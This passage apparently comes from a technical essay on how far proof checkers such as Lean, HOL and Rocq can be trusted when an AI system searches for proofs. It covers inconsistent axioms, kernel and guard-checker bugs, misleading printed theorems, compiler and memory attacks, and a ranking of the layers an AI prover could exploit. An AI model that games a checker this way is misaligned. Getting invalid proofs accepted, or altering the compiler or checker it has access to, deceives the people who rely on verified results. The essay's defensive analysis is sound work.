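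This makes Con(F) an unusual canary for an AI prover. Rute doubted that a language model would seriously try to prove something blatantly false. But Con(F) looks like a respectable open problem, and most experts believe it is true. A sound checker for a consistent logic will never accept a proof of it. If a checker accepts one, the checker has a flaw, the logic is inconsistent, or someone formalized Con(F) badly, perhaps in Rosser's way.

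A logic cannot avoid the problem by proving its own soundness one statement at a time. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if F proves "if A is provable in F, then A", F already proves A. When A is the statement False, this is Gödel's theorem. Accepting statements merely because the system has shown that proofs of them exist therefore requires an assumption from outside the system. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) developed a principle of this kind for HOL, and worked on reducing the extra assumption needed to prove HOL's consistency within HOL.

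### Harrison's two proofs about HOL

In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison came as close to self-verification as Gödel's second incompleteness theorem allows. He used HOL Light to prove that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent, and then added a stronger axiom to prove that full HOL is consistent.

HOL starts from two basic types, truth values and "individuals". The axiom of infinity makes the type of individuals infinite. Without this axiom, a set with one member can represent the individuals and a set with two members can represent the truth values. Every type built from these, such as the functions from individuals to truth values, is then finite. All of them fit inside one infinite set, which full HOL can supply.

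With the axiom of infinity, the individuals need an infinite set, such as the natural numbers. HOL can then form the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that set, and so on, each larger than the last. A model has to contain them all, and HOL cannot prove that any set is large enough. Harrison therefore added an axiom that such a set exists. Standard set theory proves this easily, so there is no special reason to doubt it. The consistency proofs with and without the axiom of infinity are otherwise nearly identical.

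The weaker result is still useful. Harrison reports that almost all implementation bugs in HOL systems involved renaming variables, and that these bugs produced contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. His proof covers a detailed model of the code that does the renaming. It leaves out the rules for new definitions, which made early HOL inconsistent. The proof behind Candle later included those rules.

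Harrison also considered whether a bug in HOL Light had let a false consistency proof through. He thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had met elsewhere would happen to appear there. That is reasonable for a proof that a person constructed, but much less so for one that a large search found. His stronger answer is that HOL Light can export its proofs for checking in Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but very different code.

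### From Lean to inaccessible cardinals

Most mathematicians take Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) as their foundation. Its axioms allow larger sets to be formed by collecting all the subsets of a set or by merging a family of sets. An inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size that these operations cannot reach from below. If a set is smaller than the cardinal, so is the collection of all its subsets. Merging a family of such sets also gives a set smaller than the cardinal, provided the family has fewer members than the cardinal. The sets built below an inaccessible cardinal satisfy every axiom of ZFC, so the existence of one implies that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC therefore cannot prove that one exists if ZFC is consistent.

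In a 2019 thesis, Carneiro used these cardinals to interpret Lean's universes. A true statement becomes a set with one member, and a false statement becomes the empty set. Each higher universe becomes the collection of all sets below another inaccessible cardinal. He proved that every well-typed term represents a member of the set that represents its type. A proof of False would then represent a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

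In 1997, Benjamin Werner had gone in the other direction by building models of set theory inside a type theory like Lean's. In his construction, a set consists of a type and a function that assigns a set to each item of that type. Adding universes to the type theory gives models with more inaccessible cardinals. Lean can therefore prove that ZFC is consistent, so Carneiro could not have proved Lean consistent using ZFC alone unless Lean were inconsistent.

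*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) describes the matching set theory as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Its proof needs only finitely many of them for any one theorem, so the assumption amounts to a list of axioms stating that there is at least one inaccessible cardinal, at least two, and so on. A single axiom stating that there is an infinite set of them would be stronger, because it would let set theory prove Lean consistent.

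### When consistency is not enough

Consistency is enough to trust some theorems. If a program can crash, a finite calculation can show the crash, and any logic that includes basic arithmetic can prove the result of that calculation. If the logic is consistent, it cannot also prove that the program never crashes. The same holds for Fermat's Last Theorem.

The Collatz conjecture is different because it would be false if some number's sequence grew forever, and no finite calculation could establish that. A consistent logic could therefore prove the conjecture even if it were false. Bresolin and Mamino give an example of a consistent logic that proves something false. If ZFC is consistent, adding the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" does not produce a contradiction, since otherwise ZFC would prove its own consistency.

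Bresolin and Mamino prove more than equal consistency. They show that Lean proves a statement of second-order arithmetic, which concerns whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, exactly when ZFC with the inaccessible cardinals does, under the usual translation. A mathematician who accepts that set theory should therefore believe a Lean proof that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart. The result does not cover statements about all functions on the real numbers. Bresolin and Mamino also formalised in Lean a central step of the direction from set theory to Lean. The other direction relies on Carneiro's paper proof.

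### Axioms that failed

Experts have proposed attractive foundations that turned out to be contradictory. In 1971, Per Martin-Löf wrote down a type theory with a type of all types, which was a member of itself. Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from this the following year. His paradox resembles an older one about the collection of all well-ordered collections, which would have to be longer than itself. Martin-Löf's draft had included an argument that every computation in the theory ends, but the argument relied on assumptions as strong as the theory's own.

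Rocq and Lean use numbered universes to avoid Girard's paradox, which arises if `Type` has type `Type`. In Rocq, each `Type` belongs to a higher one, but the system hides the level numbers. Adam Chlipala points out in his teaching material that Rocq therefore appears to report that `Type` has type `Type`.

A similar case arose in set theory in the late 1960s, when William Reinhardt proposed a very strong axiom stating that the universe of sets can be mapped into itself in a way that moves some sets but preserves every statement about them. Kenneth Kunen proved in 1971 that this contradicts ZFC. His proof uses the axiom of choice, so it does not settle whether the proposal also contradicts set theory without choice. More recently, the blog post *ECIC inconsistent* (2024) argues that a type theory called ECIC is inconsistent too.

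### An axiom against a termination rule

Combining two harmless parts of a system can also produce a contradiction. Rocq normally lets a recursive function call itself only on a smaller part of its input. Without this rule, a user could define a function whose return type is False and which only calls itself on the same input. The function would have the right type, so the kernel would accept its result as a proof of False.

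A December 2013 message on the Coq mailing list, cited in *Foundational Extensible Corecursion* (2015), reported that this rule conflicted with propositional extensionality, an axiom that makes two statements equal if each implies the other. One of Coq's own libraries used that axiom. In *newbie questions about homotopy theory & advantage of UF/Coq*, Maxime Dénès (2014) traced the problem to how Coq's guard checker, which enforces the rule, decided what counted as a smaller part. He had a patch, but found it harder to avoid also rejecting legitimate functions.

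A related version of the problem, for types with infinitely deep items, then appeared in Agda, another proof assistant. Dénès (2014), in *Propositional extensionality*, took this as a sign that the problem was "more than just an implementation bug". He tightened Coq's termination rule the same year. The axiom itself holds in Carneiro's kind of model, where two statements that imply each other are the same set. This suggests that the termination rule was at fault.

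The same combination caused trouble again twelve years later. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes a proof of False that uses two axioms about equality between types. The guard checker failed to recheck its record of the smaller parts after a rewrite changed a type. Both axioms follow from univalence, the principle that equivalent types are equal, and VulnCheck attributes the contradiction to the guard check because the axioms are consistent with Rocq's logic. Rocq's developers had not yet merged a proposed fix, according to an August 2026 copy of the advisory. Tan and Forster note that the guard checker is about 1,000 lines of code, which several people have revised since 1994, and that it has no exact specification. Without one, nobody can prove that what the checker accepts is consistent.

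### Why each added axiom invites a search

If an added axiom contradicts itself or another axiom, every correct kernel will accept proofs that use the contradiction, so independent checking cannot catch the flaw. Developers have to withdraw the axiom because a code patch cannot fix it, and every theorem that depends on the axiom is then unproved.

Adding axioms also multiplies the combinations that could fail. Ten optional axioms form 1,013 combinations of two or more. People tend to examine only the combinations their libraries need, but an automated search can try them all. *Church's thesis and related axioms in Coq's type theory* (2020) describes two axioms that are inconsistent together. One supplies a program code for every function on the natural numbers, and the other makes functions equal if they give the same result for every input. Together they would provide a test for whether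 a function is always zero, which contradicts the first axiom. A weaker version of the first axiom, in which the code exists but nobody can extract it, avoids this argument.

The Coq developers' list of critical bugs, in Debian's *critical-bugs.md*, has six entries under its heading for conflicts with axioms in the library. Three are about logical axioms and three are about floating-point numbers.

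Even a good axiom can help someone exploit a kernel bug. Lean's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* describes a proof of False that a checker accepts if it fails to reject a type that may or may not be a statement. The proof's only axiom is propositional extensionality, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms, so the printed list of axioms would look normal.

Comparator's list of permitted axioms removes most of these targets, because a prover cannot add axioms of its own. The remaining risk is in the standard axioms and the logic itself.

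### Could a search refute a standard foundation?

Nobody can prove that a proof checker's foundations are consistent without assuming a stronger system, which might itself be inconsistent. A few prominent mathematicians have taken the possibility of inconsistency seriously. Vladimir Voevodsky, who proposed univalence, gave a lecture in 2010 on what mathematicians should do if their foundations were inconsistent. In 2011, Edward Nelson announced a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic. Terence Tao found an error in the argument, and Nelson withdrew it within days.

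People who worry about a refutation can point out that ordinary mathematics uses only a small part of what ZFC or Lean allows. Like a checker's good record with human users, a century without a contradiction is then only weak evidence about the strange constructions that an AI search might try. Martin-Löf and Reinhardt were experts, and their proposals looked reasonable until someone refuted them.

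Most of the historical evidence points the other way. The contradictions in those proposals were found within a few years, and each proposal included an unusually strong claim about the whole universe of types or sets. ZFC has survived much longer, and set theorists have studied axioms far stronger than inaccessible cardinals. A contradiction in ZFC with inaccessible cardinals would carry over to those stronger theories, so work on them has also tested the weaker assumptions. The axioms also have a clear interpretation, in which sets are formed in stages and each set is built only from sets formed earlier.

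The two sides mainly disagree about whether past mathematical work is a fair sample of the proofs a search could find. That work was more adversarial than ordinary use of a proof assistant, since logicians were looking for contradictions. This makes a refutation of ZFC much less likely than another kernel bug, but it doesn't establish the probability of either. Even if ZFC is inconsistent, the shortest proof of a contradiction could have more steps than any computer could write down, in which case no search would find one and no checker would accept one.

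### What relative consistency and weaker logics gain

A relative consistency proof shows that a contradiction in one system would produce a contradiction in another, which lets people rely on the system they know better. Gödel used this method to show that the axiom of choice is safe to add to the rest of set theory (ZF). Within any universe of sets, he picked out a smaller one where choice holds, so a contradiction in ZF with choice (ZFC) would yield one in ZF. Paulson checked the proof by machine in *The Relative Consistency of the Axiom of Choice Mechanized Using Isabelle/ZF*, but he found the result not entirely satisfactory because two parts did not fit together without a formal account of the surrounding logic.

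Such proofs also help developers interpret a proof of False. If Carneiro's argument is right, a contradiction in the rules he analysed would mean that a well-studied set theory is also inconsistent. A missing check in the code is far more likely, so developers have good reason to look for one first. That reasoning is weaker for the Lean 4 features that his proof does not directly cover.

Choosing a weaker logic reduces what people have to assume. The table shows how the logics build on one another:

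| Logic | A system that can prove it consistent |
|---|---|
| Milawa's logic | HOL |
| HOL without the axiom of infinity | HOL |
| HOL | HOL with Harrison's added axiom, or ZFC |
| ZFC | Lean |
| Lean with a fixed number of universes | Lean with enough further universes |
| Lean's full logic, as Carneiro described it | ZFC with an infinite set of inaccessible cardinals |

The fifth row follows from Bresolin and Mamino's theorem. The consistency of a limited version of Lean is a statement about whole numbers, and ZFC with enough inaccessible cardinals proves it, so Lean proves it too.

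A user of HOL therefore needs to believe less than a user of Lean. The difference rarely matters for a theorem about a circuit or a sorting program, which would be provable in either. It could matter for a proof from an AI search, because the search may use high universes that a person would have no reason to use. Lean's command for printing axioms would not reveal their use, since universes are part of the logic.

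Leaving out an axiom may weaken a logic less than expected. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) reports that a type theory with excluded middle but without choice proves ZF consistent. This result also bears on a claim Voevodsky made in a 2010 talk, published as *The equivalence axiom and univalent models of type theory* (2014). He believed that a proof of False in Coq from univalence, excluded middle and a form of choice would make ZFC inconsistent, although he had not checked mutual and coinductive definitions. If his claim could be proved by ordinary means, Coq with those axioms could prove its own consistency, so proving the claim would require a set theory stronger than ZFC.

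Translating proofs can give users of a strong system some of the benefits of a more familiar one. Bresolin and Mamino mention a program by Krauss and Schropp that converts Isabelle/HOL proofs into proofs in Isabelle's version of set theory. They suggest a similar translator for Lean proofs about second-order arithmetic. Someone would first have to formalise Carneiro's model in Isabelle, which would also produce a Lean kernel verified outside Lean. Bresolin and Mamino are not sure this would be practical.

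## What remains to be trusted beneath a proved kernel

Even if Lean's logic is consistent and the source code of a Lean kernel is proved correct, the kernel still relies on the compiler that turns it into machine code, and on a runtime, a processor and memory chips. A parser turns the user's text into the expression that the kernel checks, and a printer turns expressions back into text for people to read. An error in any of these can make a false claim look proved. When an AI is searching for proofs, how much such an error matters depends on whether the AI can trigger it by what it writes.

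### Reading what the checker prints

Pollack pointed out that however good a kernel is, its users also have to trust the program that displays its theorems. He complained that discussions of LCF-style systems often treat the kernel as the only critical code.

The extra code is substantial. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), Adams counted 900 lines for HOL Light's logical core, including supporting library code, and 2,300 with the parser, printer and other basic functions. For Coq, he counted about 13,000 and 47,000.

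Freek Wiedijk named one kind of display failure "Pollack-inconsistency". A system has it if it can't correctly read back the formulas that it printed itself. Adams gives a harmless example, in which HOL Light displays this theorem about natural numbers:

```
|- ?x. !y. y = x
```

The kernel proved only that some number equals a variable, which Adams had named with the five characters `!y. y`. The printed line appears to state that some number equals every number, because in HOL Light `?` means "there is" and `!` means "for every". Anyone who typed the line back into HOL Light would get that false statement.

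In a mailing-list exchange, Kubota described how his system R0 tests itself by printing all its proofs, reading them back in and printing them again. It stops if the two outputs differ. Adams replied that this doesn't guarantee a faithful display. A system that printed "true" as "false", and read "false" as "true", would pass every such test.

Misleading names can also arise by accident. Adams notes that an automatic proof routine might generate variable names that contain odd characters or clash with the names of constants, and that these could end up in the final theorem. An AI prover chooses names all the time, but its training normally rewards acceptance by the checker, regardless of how the theorem is displayed, so training is not particularly likely to favour names that fool readers.

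Reading the proof files is not a dependable alternative. Adams printed part of a real HOL Light file in his paper and revealed several pages later that he had doctored it to prove a false theorem. He recommended an audit that avoids the original files as far as possible:

1. Rerun the project in its own proof assistant and find the final theorem.
2. Export the proof steps and replay them in a second system that the auditor trusts.
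3. In that second system, inspect the display settings, the axioms, the final theorem and every definition that the theorem uses.

Adams built HOL Zero as the second system. It prints formulas unambiguously, and he offered $100 to anyone who found a flaw in its logic or display. As of 2016, the most recent flaw on his list dated from 2011.

Adams tried the process on the main text of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Exporting took about seven hours, and HOL Zero replayed the result in about six. HOL Zero showed no added axioms and displayed the same final theorem as HOL Light. The test was limited because Adams had worked on the Kepler project and the main text is only part of the proof. The complete result also combines theorems from about 600 separate HOL Light sessions, so an auditor would have to confirm that all the sessions used compatible definitions.

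Adams's auditor has to trust the printer, while a user of comparator has to trust the parser and elaborator. The comparator user writes the statement in advance, so a deceptive name in the submitted proof can't mislead them about what the theorem is.

### A compiler that hides a change

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading a program's source code may not be enough. An attacker could proceed in three steps:

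1. Change the compiler so that it recognises the program that checks passwords at login, and makes that program accept a secret password too.
2. Make the compiler recognise its own source code as well, and insert both changes whenever it compiles itself.
3. Compile the altered compiler once, then restore its original source.

Afterwards, the source code of the login program and the compiler looks clean, but every new copy of the compiler contains the hidden changes. The same method would work on a proof checker. The compiler could recognise a kernel and leave out one of its checks, and nobody would find the omission by reading the kernel's source code.

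David A. Wheeler published a test for this attack in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. It uses a second compiler, T, to examine the suspect compiler, A:

```
stage 1 = source of A, compiled by T
stage 2 = source of A, compiled by stage 1
test:     is stage 2 identical to A?
```

Stage 1 will differ from A because T generates different machine code, but it should behave the same. Stage 2 should then match A byte for byte, provided that A's developers built it by compiling its source with A itself and that A's output doesn't vary between runs. T may have other faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same hidden change. A match shows that A corresponds to its source code, but an ordinary bug in that code would still pass the test.

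Users can reduce the risk from ordinary bugs by compiling the checker with several compilers and running it on different operating systems and processors. Pollack thought it unlikely that a fault in one such platform would make the checker accept an invalid proof, and "incredible" that independent platforms would produce the same error.

A verified compiler removes translation errors from the parts its proof covers. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported on Csmith, a program that tests C compilers with randomly generated code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts that when they tested CompCert, a partly verified C compiler, they found no bugs in its verified optimisation stages but did find some in its unverified front end.

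A proof about a compiler's source code doesn't rule out Thompson's attack, because some other compiler has to turn that source into a program. CompCert's developers use the ordinary OCaml compiler for this. The proof for Candle avoids this problem because it covers the machine code.

Pollack argued that a verification of everything below the checker is itself a formal proof, far too long for a person to read, so believing it requires already trusting a proof checker. He suggested that people might avoid this circularity by checking the proof on a very simple computer that they could understand directly. Even then, the proof would rest on a formal model of the hardware, and only physical experiments can show that the model fits the actual machine.

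### When compiled code supplies the answer

A compiler error can normally affect a Lean proof only by changing how Lean or its kernel behaves. Native evaluation, the faster variant of `decide` mentioned earlier, gives compiled code a more direct role. Suppose a user wants to prove that a certain ten-digit number is prime:

1. Lean finds a procedure that decides whether a number is prime.
2. Lean's compiler turns the procedure into machine code, and may substitute faster versions of some library functions.
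3. The processor runs the code.
4. If the answer is "true", Lean adds an axiom recording that answer, and the kernel derives the theorem from the axiom.

The kernel never repeats the calculation, so it can't detect when a substituted function gives a different answer from the definition it replaced. According to Lean's reference manual, every such substitution in the libraries adds to the trusted base, because each replacement has to be equivalent to the original.

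The manual calls specific uses of native evaluation inside honest tactics, such as `bv_decide`, generally trustworthy, because the code they depend on is fixed and vetted. It distinguishes these from direct calls, where the user can choose any function and any input. A single mismatch between a definition and its compiled version is then enough to produce an invalid proof, and a search could look for one throughout the library.

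According to Trail of Bits, the string function behind the supposed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had such a disagreement between its definition and its compiled code in every stable version up to 4.33.1. The kernel evaluated the definition correctly and correctly applied the axiom that recorded the compiled code's answer. The error was in the compiled version of this one library function, and native evaluation carried the wrong answer into the proof.

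The additional axiom's name also matters to anyone who filters proofs automatically. An older edition of Lean's manual tells users to look for `Lean.trustCompiler`, but in the output that Trail of Bits published, the axiom's name begins with the name of the theorem. A script that searched for the older name would have missed it. Checking against a list of permitted axioms, as comparator does, catches the axiom under any name. Separate kernels can't confirm the calculation because they have no access to Lean's compiler, so the manual advises anyone who needs external checking to avoid native evaluation.

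Banning the axiom does not protect users of verified software. If a program calls the faulty string function, a theorem about the program applies to the function's definition, but the computer runs the compiled version. The program may therefore not do what the theorem states, even if the theorem is valid and depends only on the three standard axioms.

### A hundred million attempts to crash a verified program

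A few months before he reduced Kumar's Collatz project to a proof of False, Kiran Gopinathan tested how well a proof protects running software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the experiment, which he ran on lean-zip. Ten AI agents had written this version of the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems states that compressing less than a gigabyte of data and then decompressing it returns the original data.

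Gopinathan assigned an AI agent, a Claude model, to find bugs. He removed the theorems, the documentation and the optional links to the C version of zlib so that the agent would not learn about the proofs and give up. For about 19 hours, the agent ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. It also wrote 48 files by hand, based on known kinds of zlib vulnerability.

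The fuzzers ran the software 105,823,818 times and found four inputs that crashed it. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. They did find two faults outside the proofs:

- **The archive parser.** This part reads the file sizes declared in a ZIP archive, and nobody had proved anything about it. It didn't compare a declared size with the actual size of the file, so a tiny archive could make the program request more memory than the computer had and crash.
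- **Lean's runtime.** To store an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size. It didn't check whether the sum was too large for a 64-bit number. A request for 2^64 − 1 bytes therefore wrapped around and reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could then write past the end of that space.

The runtime fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and it affected programs that had nothing to do with compression. Gopinathan reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix awaiting approval when he published his account.

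The clean result for lean-zip's own code is impressive, but the theorem about compression can't fully explain it. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip's compressor produced, while five of the six parts the fuzzers attacked read compressed data or archives that might come from anywhere. Claude, which did not know about the proofs, credited Lean's type system and its rules for recursion. Much of the protection may therefore have come simply from writing the program in Lean.

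The two known ways to trigger the runtime fault are reading from a file and requesting random bytes. A metaprogram could do either, but a kernel that reads an exported text file doesn't run any code from it, so these triggers are less of a concern for a proof checker. The reference-counting fault described earlier was more dangerous because it could lead to a proof of False.

Adams listed errors in the supporting software and hardware among his "lesser concerns", which he considered extremely unlikely to cause trouble even in large projects. That judgment was sensible for teams of mathematicians in 2016. It fits less well with his own advice that auditors should assume malicious intent, and the faults of 2026 make it hard to defend for Lean's runtime when an AI system writes the proofs.

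### Faulty processors and disturbed memory

A stray particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory at random, but the error would have to occur in the right place to get an invalid proof accepted. The main text of the Kepler proof required about 1.3 billion basic inferences, according to Adams. Suppose an invalid proof of that length has one bad step, and a random fault makes the checker accept whichever step it is working on. The chance that it is the bad step is about 1 in 1.3 billion. A prover can't improve those odds by writing the proof differently, and a second run would almost certainly reject the proof.

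Some processors make the same mistake repeatedly. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few defective cores per several thousand machines. One core made a consistent error in encryption. It decrypted its own output correctly, so a test on that core showed nothing wrong, but other machines decrypted the same output to gibberish. Repeating a proof check on the same core could repeat an error, so a second run should use a different machine.

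Shaobu Wang and colleagues (2023) studied more than a million processors at Alibaba and found this kind of defect in about 3.6 of every 10,000. At that rate, two processors chosen at random would both be defective about once in 8 million pairs. For both to accept the same invalid proof, they would also have to go wrong on the same step.

Training is unlikely to make a prover exploit such a defect. Suppose one processor in 3,000 always accepts a certain kind of invalid proof and the others always reject it. If the developers spread attempts evenly across the processors, the exploit earns an average reward of about 0.0003. In the simple training model used earlier, honest proving earns 0.1, so the odds of the prover choosing the exploit over honest proving would shrink by almost 10% per step. Those odds could rise only on problems that honest attempts solve less than once in 3,000 tries.

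Memory faults that a program causes on purpose are more serious. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues repeatedly accessed some memory cells to cause errors in others nearby, and succeeded in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. Other researchers then used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to take control of computers.

An attacker can exploit a memory error without choosing which bit flips. In 2003, Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel wrote a Java program that filled memory with specially arranged data and waited for an error, which they could cause by heating the chips. About 70% of single-bit errors let the program escape the restrictions of Java's type system. LCF-style kernels use a type system to prevent users from creating false theorems, so they could be open to a similar attack. Govindavajhala and Appel named proof-carrying code as another possible target.

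Repeating the check is a weaker defence here, because a file that provokes a fault once may provoke it again on similar hardware. A metaprogram is the most plausible way to deliver such an attack, because it can choose its own pattern of memory accesses, and a sandbox that limits which files it can write doesn't limit that pattern. An exported proof contains no code, but it determines which calculations the kernel performs. It could cause a fault only if those calculations produced fast, precisely placed memory accesses. None of the exploits reported against Lean and Rocq in 2026 worked this way.

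### Which layers a search could reach

The table ranks the layers from the easiest for a proof-writing search to reach to the hardest.

| Layer | What the prover would have to do | Evidence | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled library functions, through native evaluation | Use a standard tactic on a function whose two versions disagree | The string fault that Trail of Bits found | Permit only the standard axioms |
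| Runtime and arithmetic library | Write declarations that push the kernel into a memory or arithmetic error | The reference-counting fault that Selsam found with OpenAI's models | Use a kernel that needs neither |
| Parser and printer | Choose misleading names or notation | Adams's HOL Light example | Compare the statement with a trusted copy |
| Accidental compiler errors | Find an input that reaches wrongly compiled code | Csmith's bugs in CompCert's unverified front end | Use several compilers or a verified one |
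| Deliberate memory faults | Control the pattern of memory accesses | Rowhammer attacks by ordinary programs | Check the exported proof on another machine |
| Hidden changes in a compiler | Alter the compiler before anyone builds the checker with it | Thompson's demonstration | Diverse double-compiling |
| Random faults and defective processors | Nothing, except submit more proofs and wait | Defect rates at Google and Alibaba | Repeat the check on another machine |

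Native evaluation ranks first because a prover can call the tactic by name, much as DeepSeek's model used `apply?`, without access to the kernel's memory. It is also the easiest layer to close off. Once developers forbid extra axioms, the runtime becomes the weakest layer. The parser and printer rank below the runtime because misleading names, though easy to write, work only against a person who relies on the display. The order of the lower rows is less certain because it rests on attacks against other kinds of software.

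Running nanoda on a second machine guards against several of these problems. Nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime or GMP, and the second machine has different memory and a different processor. This protects less against compiler errors, because nanoda is written in Rust, whose standard compiler uses the same code generator, LLVM, as the C++ compiler Clang. If the official kernel was compiled with Clang, an error in LLVM could affect both kernels.

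The ranking also assumes that the prover can submit only proofs. An AI agent with write access to the machine where developers build the checker could alter the compiler or replace the checker. Hidden compiler changes would then move from near the bottom of the table to near the top, and the kernel's correctness proof would offer no protection, because the program that ran would not be the one proved correct.
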